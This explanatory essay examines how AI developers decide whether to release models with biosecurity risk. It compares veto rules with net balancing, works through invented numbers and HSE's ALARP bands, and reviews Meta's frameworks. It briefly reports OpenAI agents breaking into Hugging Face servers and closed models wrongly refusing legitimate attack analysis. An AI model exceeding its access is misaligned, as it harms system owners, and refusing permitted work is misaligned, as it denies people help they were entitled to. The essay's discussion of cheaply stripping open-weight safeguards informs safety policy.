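# Vetoes and Net Balancing in Decisions to Release AI Models

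## How a release decision is made and where the choice arises

A developer that has trained an AI model has to decide whether to release it, and in what form. The decision is hardest when the model would help many scientists but also seriously help someone trying to make a pathogen. The developer can follow one of two basic rules in such a case. Under a veto rule, it refuses release if the risk in any one domain, such as biological weapons, exceeds the limit for that domain, whatever the benefits. Under net balancing, it weighs all the risks and benefits together and releases the model if the benefits outweigh the risks.

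Biology routinely produces this conflict because it is a dual-use field, in which the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra says that a model that reasons well about complex biological systems can support research, diagnostics and teaching, but could also suggest harmful designs in the wrong hands. Similarly, she says that AI agents that plan and carry out laboratory work could make science more efficient but also lower the barriers to dangerous experiments. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the great bulk of AI use in biology is legitimate, and only a narrow portion of the material is dangerous. A developer would not face a hard choice if it could remove that portion without affecting legitimate use.

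### From threat model to decision

Before deciding whether to release an AI model, developers usually model the threats, test its capabilities, add safeguards, and then estimate the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place).

A threat model describes who might misuse the model, what they would be trying to do, and at which steps the model could help. Guerra, in an interview with RAND, points out that getting information out of a model is a small step, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND (2026) noted, when announcing a report on layered defences against biological attack, that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group or a state programme is harder to stop. Meta also distinguished between attackers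 when it tested Code World Model, a model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses two scenarios: medium-impact chemical and biological weapons spreading to people of low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons spreading to people of high skill.

The developer then tests whether the model has the abilities that its scenarios require. Meta's tests covered the design and troubleshooting of biological protocols, dual-use skills relevant to harmful agents, and workflows that lead directly to a harmful agent or to a deliberate stand-in for one. Such tests cover only parts of a scenario, and Guerra concedes that nobody has a good way to test a whole one. They also become outdated quickly. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing that estimates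 how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many of the benchmark tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which theory connects with real-world risk.

The tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. If 5 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory procedure with a textbook and a search engine, and 15 in 100 could do it with the model as well, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers disagree about how much uplift models provide. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. SecureBio and RAND researchers analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial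 with novices and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire. The trial is the better evidence about novices because it followed people doing real laboratory work, but it doesn't show how much a model newer than those of 2025 could help a skilled user.

Many developers ask the narrower question of whether a release adds risk beyond what existing models and tools already pose. This added risk is called marginal risk. A model that explains how to grow a virus no better than a free model already does has almost no marginal risk on that point, even if the explanation is dangerous. Meta assessed marginal risk when it found that Code World Model performed at or below the level of similar open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

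The marginal risk a developer measures depends on the baseline, the state of the world used for comparison. A baseline may stay fixed at a date or move with each new release. NIST, the American standards agency, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. With that finding, a moving baseline for cyber risk rose to the level of Kimi K3, while a baseline fixed at June 2026 stayed where it was. With a moving baseline, successive developers can each report a small marginal risk while total risk keeps growing.

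The developer next considers safeguards, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send and receive, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents in biology, lists several such measures, along with stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA. DNA suppliers do that screening, so a model's residual risk depends partly on people outside the company that trained it. RAND's report on layered defences argues that no single intervention is enough, identifies nine, and warns that some will take years to build. A developer that relies on them therefore has to check which ones exist on the day of release.

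To make a release decision, the developer needs a limit to compare its findings with. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not its critical level, and deployed precautionary mitigations. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a company might refuse to release any model that it thinks has more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an attack that kills a thousand people. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a test can show whether a model has an ability. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but someone has to estimate the probability of harm because no benchmark measures it.

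The developer normally decides whether to release a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, surveyed the rules for open-weight models in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release one. They describe safety practice as voluntary and dependent on the company. One company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable model after very little evaluation.

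### The forms of release

A developer can release a model to different degrees. It can keep the model for its own staff. It can give access to outsiders whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can offer the model to everyone through a public interface, such as a chat website or a connection for other companies' software, while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Or it can publish the weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves.

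In the first three forms, the developer keeps control of the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats monitoring after deployment as conditional on that control. For example, Anthropic recently discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so because the models ran on a closed system that it oversaw.

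Vetted access is the least developed of the four. According to *BioTIER*, most policies assume that a model is either public or private, and offer little guidance on access for verified researchers. Guerra would like more of it, and points to human genome data, which scientists can use under managed access even though it is not open to everyone. *ABC-Bench* proposes that developers suppress the ability to help users evade the screening of DNA orders in every version of a model. Developers could offer other abilities, such as designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots, in tiers according to who is asking.

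A developer that refuses to publish the pathogen-capable model openly may still be able to give it to a few hundred vetted laboratories. This would preserve some of the benefit, so a veto on open publication would cause a smaller loss than if the only options were full release and no release. The size of that loss matters when choosing between a veto rule and net balancing.

### Why open weights are the hard case

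Once a model's weights are public, whoever downloads them controls the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a user can remove these safeguards by training the model further for a harmful purpose, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, or undoing the earlier safety training. The report adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing one model can weaken the protection of others.

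Guerra said in 2026 that her team at RAND had evaluated a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced systems available. The team also tested how hard it was to remove the safeguards by tampering with the models. Guerra described this as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and thinks many capable actors could do it. She did not name the models or give a cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives an order of magnitude, estimating that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars even when a model resists thousands of steps of hostile retraining.

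Safeguards for open models may improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes "weight locking", a method for open models trained on genomes that makes retraining less effective at recovering restricted knowledge of viruses while leaving the model's ordinary behaviour intact. Guerra doubts that tamper-resistant safeguards will ever be fully achievable, though she adds that closed models are not tamper-free either. The difference is that the operator of a closed model can repair a weakness after someone has exploited it.

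The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw all the existing copies or make sure that they all receive a safety update. RAND's tests did not examine this point, but it follows from the fact that weights are files, which people can copy. As a result, Guerra states, developers can no longer enforce safety controls after release.

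The two properties change what a developer must estimate. For a hosted model, residual risk is the risk with working safeguards, and the developer can revise its estimate as it watches what users do. For an open-weight model, the developer has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and its estimate must hold for as long as copies exist, even against techniques nobody has invented yet. The relevant test is therefore for the developer to attack its own model before publishing it, which few do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which such a test using hostile retraining had been reported. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families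 released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

The dangers of open weights do not by themselves justify refusing to release a model, because the benefits come from the same source. People can run the models on their own hardware and adapt them, often at lower cost. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack. CBS News reports that the safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked the work because they misclassified the analysis as an attempted exploit. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks".

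### Two separate questions

By the final step, a decision-maker has a finding about biology, perhaps another about cyberattacks, and some idea of what the model is good for. People often speak of "weighing" these different kinds of results, and the word covers two separate questions.

Even before considering benefits, a developer has to choose how to combine risks from different domains. Suppose a model comes just under the developer's limits for both biological and cyber risk. It passes if each limit applies separately, but it may fail if the developer adds the risks together and limits the total.

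The other question is whether benefits may offset risks, and the answer to the first question does not settle it. A developer could add up all the risks, set a limit on the total and ignore the benefits. It could also set a separate limit for each domain and allow a breach of one if the benefits were large enough.

The idea of marginal risk can make it hard to distinguish estimating a risk from offsetting it. Under the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a release may increase or decrease a given risk. A model that helps defenders find and repair software flaws might lower the risk of cyberattacks, and a developer that counts this effect is still estimating cyber risk. A developer that weighs faster cancer research against the danger of an engineered pathogen is offsetting a risk, because the research does not make the pathogen less likely. The people who benefit from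 the research may also not be the ones the pathogen would harm.

A developer that does count benefits also has less evidence about them than about risks. The capability tests in the usual five steps look for dangerous abilities, and no equivalent tests are regularly run for benefits. Özcan and colleagues, who favour openness where a developer can show that it is safe, found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

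## The two rules and their mixtures, worked through on one example

The same estimates of risk and benefit can lead to opposite decisions under a veto rule and under net balancing.

### The rules as formulas

Let $r_i$ be the risk in domain $i$, where domain 1 might be biological weapons and domain 2 cyberattacks. Let $t_i$ be the limit for that domain and $B$ the total benefit of release. Under a veto rule, the developer releases the model only if

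$$r_i \le t_i \quad \text{in every domain } i.$$

The benefit $B$ does not appear in this condition, so no benefit can change the result. Under net balancing, the developer releases the model only if

$$B - \sum_i w_i r_i > 0.$$

Each weight $w_i$ converts a risk into the same unit as the benefit. If $B$ is the number of lives saved per year and $r_1$ is the yearly chance of a biological attack, $w_1$ is the number of people the attack would kill.

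A developer needs less information to apply a veto than to apply net balancing. With a veto, it can state each limit in whatever unit suits the domain, without having to compare a stolen bank account with a death. With net balancing, it needs a common unit, a weight for every risk and an estimate of $B$.

A hybrid rule requires both conditions, so it is at least as strict as either rule alone. The developer checks the limits first and works out the balance only for a model that passes them.

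A conditional veto applies to the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If $r_i(s)$ is this residual risk in domain $i$ under a set of safeguards $s$, the condition becomes $r_i(s) \le t_i$ in every domain. A developer whose model fails can add safeguards and test again, and must refuse release only if no set of safeguards it can deploy meets this condition.

An assessor can also combine risks without counting benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two ways of doing this in traditional risk management. The first is to take a weighted sum of all the risks, with heavier weights for the most relevant hazards. The second is a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk is acceptable if equal or greater reductions in risk elsewhere make up for it. Suppose a model would cause 40 expected deaths a year through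 biological attacks but prevent 50 by helping hospitals repair their software. It could satisfy this principle and still fail a biological veto. New medicines would not count in its favour, because they are a benefit and not a reduction in one of the risks under assessment.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly decide on one risk at a time and say little or nothing about the total risk. They consider it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, partly because financial losses, deaths, damage to public trust and violations of rights may have no common measure. The risks also affect each other, and people can measure some much better than others. Ziosi and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. Their paper sets out open problems without trying to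 solve them, so it rejects neither rule.

Some developers already allow for balancing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The framework's example is a model that carries a high risk of malicious cyber use but would help defenders more than attackers if trusted parties had it.

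### Three bands instead of one limit

Regulators of older industries have long used a mixture of limits and balancing. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out the best-known version in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three bands:

- Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits. The operator must reduce them or stop the activity, unless there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it.
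- Risks in the middle band are tolerable if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard known as ALARP.
- Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for more to be done.

For a member of the public, the top band starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the bottom band covers risks below 1 in a million. For workers, the top band starts higher, at 1 in 1,000. HSE also proposes that a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

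The top band is a conditional veto with an escape clause. In the middle band, the operator compares the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would prevent, and must take the precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE cites a Court of Appeal case about whether a coal company should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. The court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. Although this resembles net balancing, the comparison leaves out the benefits of the activity. The value of the coal explains why people tolerate mining at all, but it doesn't excuse the company from securing the roof.

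HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites such as large chemical plants and since withdrawn, assumes that an operator in the middle band must spend at least as much as the prevented harm is worth. The ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate rises as the risk approaches the top band, and the guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework.

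*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, proposes ALARP as a way to avoid infinite risk estimates. If a release has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk, calculated as severity times probability. ALARP helps less than the paper suggests, because an operator in the middle band still has to put a value on the harm that a precaution would prevent, and if that value is infinite, no cost is ever disproportionate. The limits between the bands do help, because a developer can compare a probability with a limit without putting a value on extinction.

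### An invented model

The following model is hypothetical, and every number in the example is invented except the uplift.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. Criminals would also use it for cyberattacks and fraud, and the developer counts this harm as equal to losing 300 lives a year, which is within its limits for those domains. Without the model, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people. The model would make such an attack 1.4 times as likely. The developer's veto limit for biology is an added risk of 1 in 100,000 per year.

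The yearly chance of an attack rises from 10 in 100,000 to 14 in 100,000, so the added risk is 4 in 100,000. This is four times the limit, so under the veto rule the developer refuses to release the model.

Under net balancing, the developer multiplies the added risk by the million deaths and gets 40 expected deaths a year. The balance is 1,000 − 300 − 40 = +660 lives a year, so the developer releases the model.

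Now suppose the attack would kill 100 million people. The expected deaths rise to 4,000 a year and the balance falls to −3,300, so the developer refuses under net balancing as well. The veto's result does not change, because its limit applies to the chance of an attack, not its size. The balance changes sign at 17.5 million deaths, so the developer has to judge whether a future attack would kill more or fewer people than that.

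Net balancing can be stricter than a veto. If the model made an attack only 1.08 times as likely, the added risk would be 0.8 in 100,000, which is under the limit. But if an attack would kill 100 million people, that added risk would mean 800 expected deaths a year, against a net benefit of 700. The model would pass the veto and fail net balancing, so a developer using a hybrid rule would not release it. With these numbers, net balancing becomes the stricter rule once an attack would kill more than 70 million people.

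The developer could avoid this by making its limit depend on the number of deaths. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE extended its limit for accidents that kill 50 people by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the death toll rises. On that assumption, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 million per year, a thousand times stricter than the invented developer's 1 in 100,000. HSE intended the original figure only for major industrial sites, so it can't simply be applied to AI, but it does show how lenient the developer's limit is compared with one that a safety regulator has proposed.

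The form of release can also change the result. Suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers, with safeguards that remove 90% of the added biological risk. The added risk falls to 0.4 in 100,000, which satisfies a conditional veto. The balance is +696 if an attack would kill a million people and +300 if it would kill 100 million, so the hosted model passes every rule considered so far.

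ALARP could require the developer to do more. If the top band starts at 1 in 100,000 and the bottom band ends a hundred times lower, the same gap as in HSE's limits for the public, the hosted model is in the middle band. Suppose another safeguard would halve the remaining risk and so prevent two expected deaths a year in the million-death case. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. With a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10, the developer would have to install the safeguard unless it cost more than £33 million a year.

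If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot rely on those safeguards and has to count the full 4 in 100,000, so the veto on open publication stands. But if the hosted model kept 80% of the medical benefit and caused the same cyber harm, its balance would be +496, and the veto would reduce the net number of lives saved by 164 a year instead of the full 660.

### How much the uplift figure can bear

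The 1.4 in the example comes from a randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

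The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

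Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI assistance made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI assistance reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

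Applying this ratio to the chance of an attack is only an illustration. The ratio describes novices' success at one laboratory task. An attack involves much more, including acquiring materials and joining the steps together, which the trial left out. If an attack required three such tasks and the AI model helped equally and independently with each, the ratios would multiply to about 2.7. The trial offers little support for that, since the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. Newer AI models may also help more than those of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

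The table repeats the calculation at both ends of the interval. The balances are in lives per year and apply to open weights.

| Uplift | Added yearly risk | Veto, open weights | Veto, hosted | Balance, 1 million deaths | Balance, 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −2.6 in 100,000 | release | release | +726 | +3,300 |
| 1.4 | 4 in 100,000 | refuse | release | +660 | −3,300 |
| 2.62 | 16.2 in 100,000 | refuse | refuse | +538 | −15,500 |

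At the low end, the model would make an attack less likely, presumably because it gave would-be attackers bad advice. At the high end, even the hosted model fails the veto, because the 10% of the added risk that remains after safeguards is 1.62 in 100,000. To pass, the safeguards would have to remove about 94% of the added risk instead of 90%.

A developer that uses a veto therefore has to decide in advance which point in the interval it will compare with the limit. It would release the hosted model if it used the central estimate and withhold it if it used the upper end. Under net balancing, the developer can use the average, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the uplift. If an attack would kill a million people, the balance is positive across the whole interval, so the uncertainty about uplift doesn't affect the decision. If it would kill 100 million, the decision depends on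 where in the interval the uplift falls.

The limit in the example is also too low for existing trials to show whether a model meets it. An added risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to an uplift of 1.1, but a trial with 153 participants could not reliably detect even a doubling.

### Two arguments for a veto

A developer that wants to release a model may skew its estimates, but the arguments here apply even if it reports every number honestly.

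An obvious reason to prefer a veto is that people estimate catastrophic risks badly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $p$ be the calculated probability, $f$ the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and $q$ the chance of the catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of the catastrophe is then

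$$(1 - f)\,p + f\,q.$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do.

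Errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any correction will raise it.

In the invented example, the hosted model adds a risk of 0.4 in 100,000 only if its safeguards work. If they fail completely, it adds 4 in 100,000. The average of these two risks, weighted by their probabilities, exceeds the veto limit if the developer thinks the chance of complete failure is more than one in six.

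A supporter of net balancing can agree with all of this and put the corrected figure into the sum. Raising the hosted model's added risk from 0.4 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 adds six expected deaths a year in the million-death case and leaves the balance at +690. The veto depends on an estimate of the same probability, so it suffers from the same errors. A developer cannot avoid relying on rough estimates either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on judging risks with very large stakes, observes that there is no alternative to imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

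The argument does support a veto to a limited extent, because a developer that applies one needs fewer uncertain estimates. In the example, the developer never has to estimate how many people an attack would kill or how many lives the research would save. This helps when those two figures are much less certain than the chance of an attack, but makes little difference if that chance is the least certain of the three.

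Another argument for a veto is that some losses are too great for anything to make up for them. The entry "Risk" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) explains how ordinary expected-value reasoning, on which net balancing relies, rules out special caution about disasters. A 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die involves half as many expected deaths as a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies. Someone who values all deaths equally must therefore prefer the first risk, even though many people would accept more expected deaths to avoid the larger disaster.

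Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give a reason for that caution in a narrow class of cases they call "ruin" problems, where a whole system can fail irreversibly. In these cases, risks that look small and reasonable one at a time eventually add up to certain ruin. Averaging over good and bad years means little here, because no later years can offset the ruin.

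A developer can build some of this caution into net balancing by giving deaths in a catastrophe a heavier weight. In the million-death case, it would refuse to publish the model if it counted each such death as more than 17.5 times as bad as an ordinary one. But if it holds that no benefit could compensate for the loss, the weight becomes infinite, and it must refuse anything with the slightest chance of causing that loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers this problem and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI in general, but a developer whose own model adds a risk of one in a billion still needs a threshold below which it may ignore the risk.

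A harder objection for supporters of a veto to answer is that refusing a release also leads to deaths. In the example, the research would save 1,000 people a year, and the patients who die without it can no more be compensated than the victims of an attack could. Still, a wrongful refusal is easier to correct, because the developer can release the model a year later, with the loss of about 700 lives in the example, whereas published weights cannot be taken back.

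Who bears the risk also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exposing someone to a risk may be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Someone who faces the risk of an engineered pandemic but has no access to the new medicines could reasonably say that the system doesn't work to their advantage.

The risk of ruin is the best argument for a veto, but it applies to fewer releases than it may seem to. An attack that killed a million people would be a terrible loss, but human society would continue. The argument applies more naturally to attacks that kill around 100 million people or more, and at that scale a developer in the example would refuse to release the model under net balancing anyway. A veto would then change the decision only if the benefits were also very large. If the model saved 10,000 lives a year,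 the balance would be +5,700 even with 100 million deaths at stake, and only a veto would stop the release.

### Two arguments against a veto

Any fixed limit treats nearly identical models very differently. Suppose two models match the one in the example, except that one raises the chance of the million-death attack by a factor of 1.09 and the other by 1.11. They add 9 and 11 expected deaths a year, and their balances are +691 and +689. The developer releases the first and refuses the second, giving up a net 689 expected lives a year even though the second model adds only two more expected deaths a year than the first.

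Net balancing also has a dividing line, at a balance of zero. But a model close to that line does almost no net good or harm, so a small error there makes little difference.

HSE's rising ratio of cost to benefit partly answers this objection. An operator just below the top band already has to pay for precautions that one far below it could decline, so the change at the limit is less sudden. A conditional veto also helps, because the developer of the refused model needs to remove only about 9% of its added risk to get back to the limit. That may be easy if the developer hosts the model, but a developer that releases open weights doesn't have that option. The objection is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, where a few hundredths of uplift could decide whether a model is released and nobody can measure uplift that finely.

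Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises a related problem for absolute prohibitions. He argues that theories that give some considerations infinitely more weight than others run into trouble when it is uncertain whether those considerations apply. A ban on any chance of causing a catastrophe would be absurdly demanding, while a ban that applied only when the catastrophe was certain would almost never matter. A limit between these extremes leads to a paradox in which each of two actions is permissible but the pair is not. For example, two models that each add 0.8 in 100,000 to the risk would both pass the developer's veto, though together they add 1.6, which exceeds the limit. If the developer limited the total instead, whether it could release the second model would depend on whether it had already released the first.

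Another objection is that a veto only hides the balancing. Someone has to choose the limit, and they could hardly do so without considering what people would gain from the activity. HSE is open about this, and says its boundaries came from "much deliberation and negotiation" that reflects the values of those involved and what is practicable. It based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged that the risk from these installations, after improvements, was just tolerable. They would have had little reason to tolerate any risk if the installations had produced nothing of value.

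The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more general form of the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. He thought that a tradition which counts stealing a pin as a violation could not credibly answer with a probability limit. A complete ban on risk would forbid driving a car through a town, but the entry adds that any line between reasonable and unreasonable risks seems to need an appeal to probabilities, benefits or both.

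The invented limit, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, comes to ten expected deaths a year. A developer that chose this limit by balancing, and counted all deaths equally, must have assumed that a typical model would save a net ten or so lives a year, apart from the biological risk. The new model saves a net 700, so if the developer keeps the old limit, it is relying on a judgment about benefits that it now knows is wrong for this model.

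Defenders of vetoes can reply that the timing of the balancing still matters. A developer that sets its limit in advance estimates the benefits once for a whole class of models, instead of repeating a difficult estimate for every release. Companies may also find it easier to keep to a limit they chose before they had a product to sell, though this is a point about incentives. But if the estimates are honest and reasonably accurate, a developer that assesses each model separately should make better decisions than one that relies on an average.

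HSE, however, doesn't derive its reason for having upper limits from benefits. It says that each person has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. On that view, the 700 lives a year don't make the old limit wrong, because the people the attack would kill never agreed to be counted in the sum. The developer still has to say how much protection they are owed, and Nozick's question applies to whatever number it gives.

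## Meta: from stopping development to developing with mitigations

Meta has published two sets of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it promised to stop developing a model if the risk was critical and it could find no way to reduce it. The second version, from April 2026, does not require Meta to stop at any level of risk, though it is stricter in that it counts models as dangerous under a wider range of conditions.

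### What changed at each level

Both frameworks start from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios describing events that might be enough to cause it. In one scenario from 2025, small groups of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta then tests whether a model has the abilities the scenarios require and places it at one of three levels. The table compares the levels in version 1.1 of the first framework (Meta, 2025) with those in version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

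| Level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a scenario. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. **Deploy.** |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. **Do not release.** | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to any scenario. **Deploy with mitigations.** |
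| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. **Stop development.** | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to any scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations.** |

The word "uniquely" made the 2025 critical level very hard to reach. Meta applied it only where a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally capable models, neither would meet this test, because an attacker who was refused one could use the other. The model in the invented example would not meet it either, because most of the attacks would happen without it. Meta might have rated that model high for giving significant uplift, but it set no figure for "significant". It said the science of evaluation was not robust enough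 to set one, and left the final assessment to senior staff.

Even a critical rating did not necessarily end a project. Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and check whether other barriers still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly at the high level. If it found none, it would keep development paused until it had adequate safeguards. The veto was therefore conditional, and Meta could change the conditions after a model had failed them. It had a reason to allow this, because each scenario covered only part of the route to an attack. But it would look for the other barriers after it had paid to train the model.

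In version 2, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. Meta's change log lists "substantially contribute" as the replacement for "uniquely enable" at both the high and the critical level. But the test at the high level in 2025 was already significant uplift, so the change there was smaller than Meta suggests. Meta gives no figure for "material" either. In the invented example, the model would account for about 29% of the attacks after its release (4 in every 14), and the definition doesn't settle whether that share is material.

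The revision tightens the rules mainly at the critical level. A model can now count as critical before anyone outside Meta has used it, for example because thieves could take its weights or because it could act harmfully inside the company. On this point, Meta can fairly claim that the revision "strengthens the standards and safeguards for our most capable models".

Meta is less clear about what it must do after a critical rating. Its table of thresholds allows further development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not define "acceptable". The explanation that follows allows this only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. If the explanation takes precedence, Meta must still halt development of a critical model whose risk it cannot reduce that far, and removing the word "stop" changed little. If the table takes precedence, development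 no longer has a fixed limit.

Version 2 makes the deployment rule clearer. In 2025 Meta wrote that it would not release a high-risk model externally. It also planned to reduce the risk of such models to moderate, but did not say whether it could then release them. Version 2 allows Meta to release them once it has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards.

### Which risks can trigger a veto

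Meta applies these levels only to outcomes that meet four criteria. An outcome must be plausible, meaning Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path. It must also be catastrophic and "net new". Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy, so Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes.

In 2025, Meta counted an outcome as net new if it could not already be produced with existing tools and resources at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same people. Read literally, existing tools included other companies' AI models, so a rival's release of a dangerous model could have removed an outcome from Meta's list. Version 2 closes that gap by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison. But the baseline Meta uses to test a model still changes as other AI models improve, because Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with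 people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

The criterion also considers only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. If the attackers in the invented example could already succeed without AI at the same cost, the attack would not be net new, and the framework would not cover it even though the model made it 1.4 times as likely. Meta partly avoids this problem because most of its biological outcomes involve weapons spreading to more people or gaining new capabilities.

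### One scenario or the total

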